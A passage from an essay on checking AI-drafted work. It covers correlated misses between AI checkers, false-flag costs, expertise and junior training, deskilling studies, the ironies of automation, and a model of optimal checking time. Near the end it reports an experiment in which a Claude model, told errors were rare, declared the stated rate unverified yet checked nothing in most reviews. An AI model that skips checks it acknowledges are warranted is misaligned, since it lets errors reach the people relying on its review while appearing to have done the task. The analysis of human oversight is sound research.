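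These results compare how well the reviews read by the service's criteria. They don't measure how many errors either kind caught, because nobody planted any, and an editor comparing two reviews may not notice that the more thorough-looking one has misread the paper. Ten pairs is also a small sample. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave calls the paper provocative but argues that it doesn't substantiate its headline claims. He reached that view from his own reading, then gave the paper to Claude Opus 5.5, whose review confirmed and extended his criticisms.

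### When checkers miss the same errors

A second AI checker can catch errors that the first one misses, but how much it helps depends on how many errors both miss. Suppose one checker misses 30% of errors and another misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 6% of errors (0.3 × 0.2) will get past both. If the first checker misses every error the second one misses, 20% will get past both, which is no better than using the second checker alone.

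Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that each one misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Zubeldia and colleagues measured correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 on the astrophysics papers. At those values, the two checkers in the example would together miss between 10% and 16% of errors. A second checker is still worth having, but a firm that simply multiplied the two miss rates would expect only 6% of errors to get through.

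Correlations between checkers also vary with the type of error. Skepthical and Claude Code were close to independent on numerical errors, and each caught at least 80% of them, so together they would miss about 2%. They were also close to independent on citation errors, but each missed so many that together they would still miss about 40%.

Litvak's results show how badly the independence assumption can fail when checkers share a weakness. If his eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, they all missed seven out of 100. Pooling works well for errors that some systems find and others miss by chance, but it can't help with errors that none of them can detect.

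Criticisms of real papers show a similar pattern. When Kim and colleagues compared pairs of reviews, the points made by two AI models overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. No human reviewer made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, so adding one AI checker to a group of people brings in new points. Replacing the whole group with AI checkers would probably narrow the range of points raised.

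This overlap supports Catalini and colleagues' objection that an AI checker may share the drafter's blind spots. These experiments understate the objection, because nearly all of them planted errors in papers that people had written. When a model makes its own mistake, it has judged the mistake plausible, and a similar model is likely to do the same. Gemini left the 145 mg tablet as 160 mg even after rechecking its draft of the medication record against the video. The correlation between a drafter's errors and a checker's misses could therefore be higher than 0.54, but none of these studies measured it.

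The remedy is to give the checker something the drafter did not use. A different company's model may help a little. A calculation or a cited document should help more, because its content doesn't depend on what either model learned in training. Skepthical's lead on astrophysics citations supports this, as do Claude Code's gains on numbers and mathematics from running programs. But these methods work only where a relevant source or calculation exists, so they are little use for deciding whether a marketing plan makes sense.

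In an experiment in October 2026, Lijo told an AI reviewer that errors were rare, and it checked less and missed more. People who search for rare things show a similar tendency, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Checking less can be reasonable when errors are rare, as Lijo's formula for checking time implies. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with catch rates from papers with many planted errors, such as Litvak's, which contained ten each. A firm whose drafts are mostly sound, and which tells the model so, may get a lower catch rate from the same model.

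### The cost of false flags

People have to examine what an AI checker flags. If a checker with Opus 5.5's catch rate of 96%, and a false alarm rate of 14% to 29%, reads 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are faulty, it catches 48 of the faulty drafts and also flags 133 to 276 sound ones. People then have 181 to 324 flagged drafts to examine, of which only 15% to 27% are faulty.

Many offices would still benefit from this arrangement. People would read at most a third of the 1,000 drafts, and if they judged every flag correctly, only two of the 50 errors would escape. The human reviewer in the earlier example missed 15. This is probably the strongest practical argument for machine checking, and it doesn't require the machine to work alone.

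The saving is smaller when a checker makes many comments on each document. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent an average of 9.5 minutes judging each criticism. At that pace, judging the 512 comments that GPT-5.5 made in Litvak's test would take 81 hours, or about eight hours per paper, for a check that cost 30 cents to run. A firm could reduce that time by asking for only the most serious problems, as Kim and colleagues did, but it would then have to trust the model to rank them.

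Some kinds of flag are also wrong more often than others. In Zubeldia and colleagues' audit, 30% of the mathematical flags on clean astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those on machine-learning papers. For general issues, such as contradictions between sections, the figure was 3%. A firm that keeps such records could send the kinds that are often false to someone with the right training and let others deal with the rest quickly. If the firm accepts every flag without looking, the false ones will introduce errors into sound work.

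### What would remain for people

Deciding whether a flag is right can be harder than reading the original document. Qazinform reports that the chemist Sebastian Pios used an AI model to predict boiling points and noticed that its predictions kept differing from the values in a standard reference database. He first assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original publications, he found that the errors were in the database. Someone who trusted the more established source would have rejected a correct warning. AI checkers often get the conventions of narrow subfields wrong, so the person who overrules them needs to know those conventions.

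Omissions may remain a human task for longer than other errors. Litvak points to earlier research in which models did poorly at identifying deleted passages, even when given both the original and edited documents. A checklist may not solve the problem. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models against a standard checklist for clinical trial reports. They were good at recognising items that a report covered properly, but unreliable at detecting those it left out. Models have improved a great deal since then, and missing checklist items should be among the easier omissions to detect automatically. It is also unclear how much better people are. Litvak believes a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statement, but he didn't give his papers to any human reviewers.

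People would also judge whether the work serves its purpose. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty, significance and the adequacy of experiments out of their audit because they are hard to measure and often have no agreed answer. If the case for machine checking is right, machines should take over these judgments last. Rust wants human reviewers to concentrate on a paper's novelty and its place in wider research. The equivalent in an office is noticing that an accurate report answers the wrong question, which an AI checker can't do if nobody has said what the report is for.

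King and Worthington worry about leaving such judgements to machines even where AI reviews score better. They cite evidence that AI favours conventional and majority views, which could make research more uniform if every journal relied on a few models. King also asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science.

Someone must still answer for the decision. Rust says he no longer intends to review any paper without AI, and that leaving medical research to human reviewers alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. Гоменюк would treat the models more like a spell-checker than a full replacement for reviewers. King and Worthington suggest that an author send the journal the paper, an AI review written to the journal's instructions, and a reply to that review. An editor would read all three, could order a second AI review with private instructions, and would call in a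 human reviewer only if necessary. The journal would still need an editor who can judge an author's objections to an AI review, but far fewer reviewers.

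## The case that the scarce thing is expertise, not checking

When an AI checker flags a possible error, somebody has to decide whether the flag is right, which usually takes knowledge of the subject. Some writers conclude that there is no general skill of checking. In their view, a lawyer reviews AI-drafted contracts well because she knows contract law, which she learned mostly by drafting contracts for years, and she would be no better than anyone else at checking a bridge design. If firms pay her more as drafts get cheaper, they are paying for her experience, and a course on spotting AI errors would not make a beginner as valuable.

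Whether checking or expertise is scarce should show up in lawyers' pay. If checking is a separate skill, the better checker of two equally experienced lawyers should earn more. If expertise is scarce instead, pay should rise with experience, whether lawyers check contracts or write them.

*Where does value come from in the age of cheap execution?*, an article from the executive education provider Duke CE, argues that people learn to review financial models well only by first building a few hundred of them, badly and under supervision. It also describes a negotiation whose outcome depended on two seemingly minor terms. The AI's notes included both terms halfway down a list. A person taking notes by hand had circled them in red. An inexperienced reviewer could have confirmed that every item on the AI's list was accurate without noticing which ones mattered.

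In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that AI can't fully replace expertise if firms need the same expertise to check its work. His example is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, which filed a motion with citations that an AI system had made up. The firm's own review missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them. But this example fits his argument poorly, because the firm had plenty of legal expertise and anyone can expose an invented citation by looking it up.

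Catalini and colleagues partly agree with this position. In their formula for the cost to verify, experience is the only reviewer trait that makes a check quicker. They also expect AI to cut off the supply of that experience.

### The missing junior loop

Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing routine work, such as first drafts and simple calculations, which is also the work that AI takes over most easily. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting loss of training the missing junior loop. They model it as follows:

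yearly change in experience = δ × education^γ × (work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × experience

Education, work and simulated practice are amounts of time. δ sets how fast people learn, and d is the share of experience that is lost each year, for instance as people retire. σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulated practice is. γ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight of theory relative to practice. It is high for theoretical physics and low for starting a business.

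Suppose γ is one half, there is no simulated practice, and AI takes over three-quarters of the work juniors learned from. People then gain experience half as fast, and education would have to quadruple to make up for it. The total stock of experience shrinks slowly. If 5% of it disappears each year, a stock that was previously stable would be about 20% smaller after ten years and 39% smaller after thirty. A firm that stops training juniors today may therefore have enough reviewers for years.

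Catalini and colleagues think practice matters because theory can't predict every way real work fails. Juniors who work beside experts also see which details the experts ignore. Simulation could replace some of this practice, but if an hour of it were half as useful as an hour of real work, a junior whose practical work fell from 1,600 hours a year to 400 would need 2,400 hours of simulation to make up the difference. Employers have less reason to pay for those hours, since nobody buys the results. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a move from learning while earning to paying to practise.

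The formula leaves out time spent checking AI output. In this model, a junior who reviews drafts all day and later finds out which ones were wrong gains no experience. If people do learn from checking, AI would change how juniors train, but the number of able reviewers might not fall nearly as much.

### The codifier's curse

Reviewers who already have experience face what Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. In their model, the knowledge available to AI systems grows in two ways:

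growth in knowledge = research and development + β × time experts spend steering and checking

β is the capture rate, which measures how efficiently firms record experts' decisions and turn them into data. Suppose a tax adviser corrects an AI system's treatment of an unusual family trust. The firm logs the correction, and the next version of the system handles such trusts without her. Experts earn a premium for dealing with unusual cases, but every case they resolve becomes a little less unusual.

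Experts as a group would be better off if they all withheld their corrections. Catalini and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting against the group's interest. If one adviser refuses to correct the system, a competitor can take the fee and supply much the same knowledge.

The missing junior loop reduces the number of experts, and the codifier's curse reduces the number of cases that need one, so experts become scarcer only if their numbers fall faster than the need for them. That depends partly on how quickly new kinds of cases appear, for example when tax law changes, and the model does not include an estimate of this.

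### What happens when people learn with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

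Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than the group without AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the group that had never used it. The GPT Tutor students did about as well as that group, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. A columnist in Social Europe concludes that the results depended on who did the thinking. But even the GPT Tutor students did no better on the exam, despite their much higher practice scores, so a manager shouldn't assume that juniors who produce good work with AI are learning to do it.

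Bastani and colleagues argue that learning matters partly because users must check AI's output for mistakes. But these scores measure how well students solved problems, not how well they checked answers. A student who has forgotten how to solve an equation can still test an answer by substituting it back in.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) came closer to measuring checking. The researchers gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar code library for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), reading code, and the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin chose these topics because overseeing AI-written code requires them.

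The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

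The gap was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that both groups had read code during the tasks, but the group without AI had encountered more errors and had to fix them. This supports the idea that people learn to find errors by doing the work, but it is also consistent with learning by encountering errors, which a reviewer could do without writing code. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the programmers who encountered more errors also wrote more of the code.

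How people used the assistant may have mattered more than whether they had it:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
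| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who relied on AI to check and repair their code learned least. But the groups were very small and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may already have been better programmers. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and it didn't test whether people could spot an occasional fault in a large amount of sound code.

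Other trials have produced mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a test without AI. Access to an assistant beforehand raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had asked for explanations. In trials with 1,222 other participants, AI assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person down to the 34th percentile. The harm was mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. These trials suggest that juniors can learn while using AI, but are likely to learn less if they have it do the work.

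### Do experts lose their skill?

Established experts might also lose skill after handing part of their job to AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others.

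The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

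The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

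A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the difference between the first and last figures disappeared after adjustment for patients and other factors. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so a change in their skill would have been hard to detect.

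The difference between the countries may have to do with how the doctors used AI. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it, and may have paid less attention on days without it because they were used to the help. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since the uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap.

Two other studies are more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from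 doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

Colonoscopy is closer to checking than a mathematics exam is, because the doctor has to notice something that is easy to miss. But these doctors were looking for growths in patients, not errors in AI output, and nobody knew how many growths they missed, so the detection rate doesn't measure the share they caught. The Polish result also doesn't show that skill at checking depends on producing the kind of work being checked. Looking for growths doesn't involve producing anything, so any loss of skill would come from less practice at looking, and a full-time reviewer gets that practice all day.

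### Learning to check without producing

Plenty of people find faults in things they don't make. Proofreaders correct novels they couldn't have written. Airport screeners learn to recognise weapons by studying X-ray images of packed bags. Many auditors join a firm straight from university without ever having kept a company's books.

Someone who believes that expertise is the scarce thing can reply that proofreaders and screeners look for familiar kinds of fault, while an AI-written market analysis can fail in ways nobody has listed. Auditors, by contrast, study accounting and spend years working under more senior colleagues. How much expertise a check needs depends on the kind of error, since anyone can compare a tablet's strength with its label, but noticing an incorrect diagnosis takes medical knowledge.

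However, the auditors' example shows that knowing a subject is different from having done the work. There is strong evidence that many checks require subject knowledge, but the dispute depends on whether people can acquire that knowledge only by producing, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Even Duke CE, which insists that reviewers must first build models themselves, recommends that firms train juniors through structured review, periods spent verifying work, and deliberate exposure to failures, all of which are largely practice at checking.

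If that training works, firms could prepare reviewers by having them search old drafts for known errors. But firms would have to pay for this training without getting useful work in return, as they do from a junior who learns by drafting contracts or matching invoices to accounts. Reviewers could therefore become scarce even if people can learn to check work without producing it themselves, because no firm wants to pay for training that benefits its competitors when the trainee leaves.

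### An experiment to settle the question

A direct test would compare people who learn by producing with people who learn by checking. Researchers could recruit 400 business students who have never built a financial model and randomly assign them to four groups, each with 40 hours of training:

- The first group builds models without AI, and a teacher corrects them.
- The second looks for errors in finished models and sees the answers after each one.
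- The third spends 20 hours building and 20 hours checking.
- The fourth builds models with an AI assistant.

A week later, and again after six months, everyone would review 100 short models without help. Twenty would contain an error, and some of these errors would be of kinds that hadn't appeared in the training. The researchers would record the time taken and calculate each group's sensitivity from its catch rate and false alarm rate. They would also have the students check some legal contracts before and after the training, to see whether practice at checking one kind of work helps with another.

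The number of people needed in each group is roughly

16 ÷ (difference to detect, in standard deviations)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 people per group, the experiment could detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin's 26 per group were enough to detect a difference of only about 0.8 that reliably.

If the students who built models caught clearly more errors at the same false alarm rate, especially unfamiliar kinds of errors, the loss of junior work would seriously threaten the supply of reviewers. If the students who practised checking did as well, firms could train reviewers without having them draft first. If they also improved more on the contracts, that would be evidence that checking is a general skill. Forty hours can't reproduce ten years in a profession, so a large accounting firm could run a longer version by randomly assigning new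 graduates to either prepare or review accounts for their first year.

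## The case that people make unreliable checkers

Someone trained to find errors may catch one in a test but miss it in the five-hundredth draft of the month, after 499 sound ones. A long line of research on automation suggests that this is normal. On this view, good checking may well be scarce, but placing a person after a reliable machine is a poor way to get it. The more reliable the machine, the less work the person has to keep them alert and in practice. Higher pay wouldn't solve the problem, because few people can sustain the attention required.

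### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor of an automated system "has been given an impossible task". A firm installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. A computer can take more factors into account than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't follow each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the firm brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it has little reason to side with the operator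 when the two disagree.

This argument applies to some AI drafts more than others. A plant operator has to keep up with the plant, while a reviewer can usually take longer and look things up. A pharmacist can compare a tablet's strength with its label without being better than the model at reading video. Checking comes closer to impossible when the reviewer has only judgement to rely on, as with a forecast of next year's sales.

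People who only monitor also know less about the work in front of them. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system hasn't built up that knowledge. Similarly, a lawyer who receives a finished contract has to work out why each clause is there, which the person who drafted it already knows.

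Bainbridge also worried that the first monitors were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations wouldn't have. She therefore suggested that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators would hardly ever practise on the job. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Catalini and colleagues' missing junior loop is a version of her concern about later generations. In aviation, according to Social Europe, American regulators asked airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often because those who relied on automation were losing their skills.

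Making people record their checks may not help much. Plants used to require operators to log readings to make them pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can likewise tick a box marked "checked against source" without noticing what the source says.

### Responsibility without authority

Woods, who worked at the engineering company Westinghouse, examined a different difficulty in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He imagined a computer consultant of the kind that AI developers were then building. The user starts a session, enters the data the machine requires, and accepts or overrides its proposed solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to overrule the machine.

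That authority may be of little use in practice. If wrongly overriding the machine would have serious consequences, the user may never override it, whatever the circumstances. Other users may find grounds to reject everything it proposes. Woods called this a double bind between responsibility and authority. He contrasted it with referring a case to a human specialist, who normally takes over both.

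A loan officer, for example, might doubt an AI system's recommendation to refuse an applicant. If she approves the loan and the customer defaults, she is responsible for overriding the system. If she refuses and the customer would have repaid, nobody will know. She is better off agreeing with the system even when she thinks it is probably wrong.

Rejecting an answer can also mean starting again. Woods quoted a description of circuit-design software that did nearly all of a layout but left five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish it didn't know why the program had placed the parts where it did, and had to rethink the whole problem. Text is often easier to fix, because a reviewer can correct one figure and leave the rest alone. But a reviewer who finds a flawed argument in a long report may have to rethink most of it, much as the engineer did.

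A reviewer could instead work out an answer independently and compare it with the machine's. This prevents the machine's answer from influencing the reviewer's, but it uses up the time that automation was supposed to save. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

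Governments have nevertheless relied on human reviewers to make algorithms safe. Green (2021), a policy scholar, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them. In his view, they also create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid blame for harm the algorithms cause. Workload is part of the problem. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

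A reviewer who improves decisions can still leave the public worse off if the promise of review persuades an agency to use an algorithm it would otherwise reject. Suppose an agency would refuse to use an algorithm that gets 5% of cases wrong, but accepts it because the vendor promises that staff will catch 80% of the mistakes, leaving 1% of cases wrong. If the staff catch only 30% of the mistakes, 3.5% of cases will be wrong.

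Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This would put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a human check makes a system safe. His proposal doesn't depend on every human check failing, and he reports one case in which staff did override an algorithm's errors.

### Why attention fails

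Woods wrote in 1985 that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. Psychologists knew more about how people watch and search for things, and several of their findings are relevant to reviewing.

People detect less the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Citing a 1950 study by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, among others, Bainbridge claimed that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that automatic alarms would have to do the watching, and then asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working.

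*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that soon disappear, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A draft also stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can reread the paragraph. The half-hour limit is therefore a reason to expect reviewers to tire, but it doesn't measure how long someone can review documents.

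The prevalence effect is closer to the reviewer's situation, because it occurs even when people can look for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, a simplified version of searching luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

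People can miss rarer targets much more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These players had little at stake, but trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, according to studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one hospital, researchers slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into the ordinary workload over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of them, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

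People miss rare targets mostly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations (0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies tended to find the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

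*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that people also give up sooner as targets get rarer, looking at fewer objects and deciding more quickly that nothing is there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. The explanation matters to an employer because it affects which remedies can work. Reviewers who demand too much evidence can start flagging weaker suspicions, though this will also produce more false alarms. That won't help when reviewers miss an error because their minds wandered, since they never suspected anything.

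Both effects can occur without a machine, since people also miss rare errors in each other's work, but complacency and automation bias occur only with one. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on these two problems in 2010, and Green draws on their review. Complacent operators check an automatic system less than they should, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias can also lead people to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners.

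A columnist in Social Europe who works with Norwegian newspapers imagines how this might happen to an editor who checks AI summaries. For a month the editor finds nothing wrong. She keeps reading, but "the eye slides", and she no longer expects the one summary in a thousand that is false. Several effects combine here, because errors are rare, the work is repetitive, and the system has earned her trust.

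The fluency of AI text probably makes this worse. Woods wondered whether people could filter out a machine's mistakes by noticing when an answer looked odd for that type of problem. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, which language models seldom do. In September 2023 the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. According to Social Europe, the mistake came from one misread word in a story about a photo shoot in which he played a Viking. An attentive editor would question such startling news, but would see no reason to check an equally fluent summary that got the date of his next match wrong.

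### When checking less is rational

Checking less can be reasonable rather than careless when errors are rare, because most checks find nothing and the reviewer could spend the time on something else. Lijo, an independent researcher, derives a formula for checking time from the mathematics of searching for lost or hidden objects.

He assumes a steady search, in which every minute is equally likely to turn up the error. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then

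catch probability = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes and an 86% chance in ten. The second five minutes add less because the reviewer may already have found it.

An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes of somebody's time later, so finding it saves c − R minutes. If a share q of drafts are faulty, the first minute of checking has roughly a q/κ chance of finding an error. It is worth spending only if the expected saving exceeds one minute:

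q × (c − R) ÷ κ > 1

Rearranging this gives the threshold error rate, below which the reviewer shouldn't check at all:

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

With the figures used earlier (five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 lost if it is missed), the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%.

Above the threshold, the reviewer starts checking. Each minute of checking without finding an error makes it less likely that the draft contains one, so the next minute is worth less. The reviewer should stop when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to q†, because at that point another minute of checking saves no more than the reviewer's time is worth. Setting q × e^(−V/κ) equal to q† gives the best checking time, V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†). The table shows the results as the AI improves.

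| Error rate before review | Best checking time per draft | Share of errors caught | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

As the error rate before review falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 92% to 15%. Customers still receive the same number of faulty drafts, and the reviewer saves more than 11 minutes on each draft, though a manager might conclude from the catch rate that the reviewer has become lazy. Until the AI is good enough to use unchecked, improving it makes the work faster but not more accurate. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. Halving the average time it takes to find an error halves the error rate after review.

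The prevalence effect can be partly rational, because the best threshold for flagging rises as errors get rarer. The total number of misses can fall even as the miss rate rises. At the rates in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 searches would produce 35 misses when half the pictures contain a tool, and three when 1% do.

These calculations justify the reviewer's behavior only if the reviewer correctly estimates the damage from missed errors. Suppose a missed error causes 60,000 minutes of damage instead of 600, and 1% of drafts are faulty. A reviewer who still spends 0.8 minutes on each draft allows an average of about 508 minutes of later damage per draft. Spending 24 minutes on each draft would cut that to five minutes. Reviewers may also ignore damage that falls on others. A reviewer who counts only a fifth of the original 600 minutes has a threshold of 4.5% instead of 0.85%, and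 so misses more than five times as many errors when the AI's error rate is 10%.

### What over-trust costs

Reviewers also have to know how often the AI is wrong, and few do. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the error rate is m times lower than it really is lets through m times as many errors, provided both the mistaken reviewer and a well-informed one would do some checking. Including the later damage, the mistake costs an average of

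κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft. If the true error rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%, checking and repairs take about 12 minutes less per draft. But the share of faulty drafts that escape rises from 0.85% to 8.5% of all drafts, which costs about 46 minutes later. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft, although anyone who measures only the reviewer's time will record a saving.

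Too much distrust does less harm than too much trust. A reviewer who believes the error rate is 10% when it is really 1% wastes only about seven minutes per draft. Someone who is unsure how good the AI is should therefore check too much rather than too little, at least in the model.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked less when Lijo told it errors were rare. It was reviewing short financial briefs and could look up the figures in them. In 30% of the drafts, one figure was wrong. When he told the model the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Its instructions set a price for each lookup and each missed error, and at those prices checking every figure wasn't worthwhile if the error rate was below 4.5%. So the model behaved sensibly on the information it had. Adding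 an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but people sometimes show the same pattern. Lijo reanalyses a study in which consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would handle it badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took an average of 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have checked less carefully because they thought little depended on their answer. The published data can't rule out the second explanation.

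The exact figures assume that each draft contains at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and there are no false alarms. They also assume that the reviewer decides in advance how long to look and reads the whole draft. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, the share of drafts that pass review with an error is no longer constant. It falls from 0.84% to 0.60% as the AI's error rate rises from 2% to 30%. If the chance of finding an error changes from minute to minute, the formula for checking time also fails. But over-trust did not make the reviewer slower or more accurate in any of the 12 variations Lijo tried.

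The assumption of a steady search matters most here, because research on attention contradicts it. A tired reviewer takes longer to find an error. If the average time rises from five minutes to ten, the threshold doubles to 1.7%. At an error rate of 10%, the tired reviewer should spend almost 18 minutes on each draft instead of 12, and will still miss twice as many errors. The model also assumes that the reviewer would eventually find any error, but someone without medical training might never recognize an incorrect diagnosis.

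### How far the argument reaches

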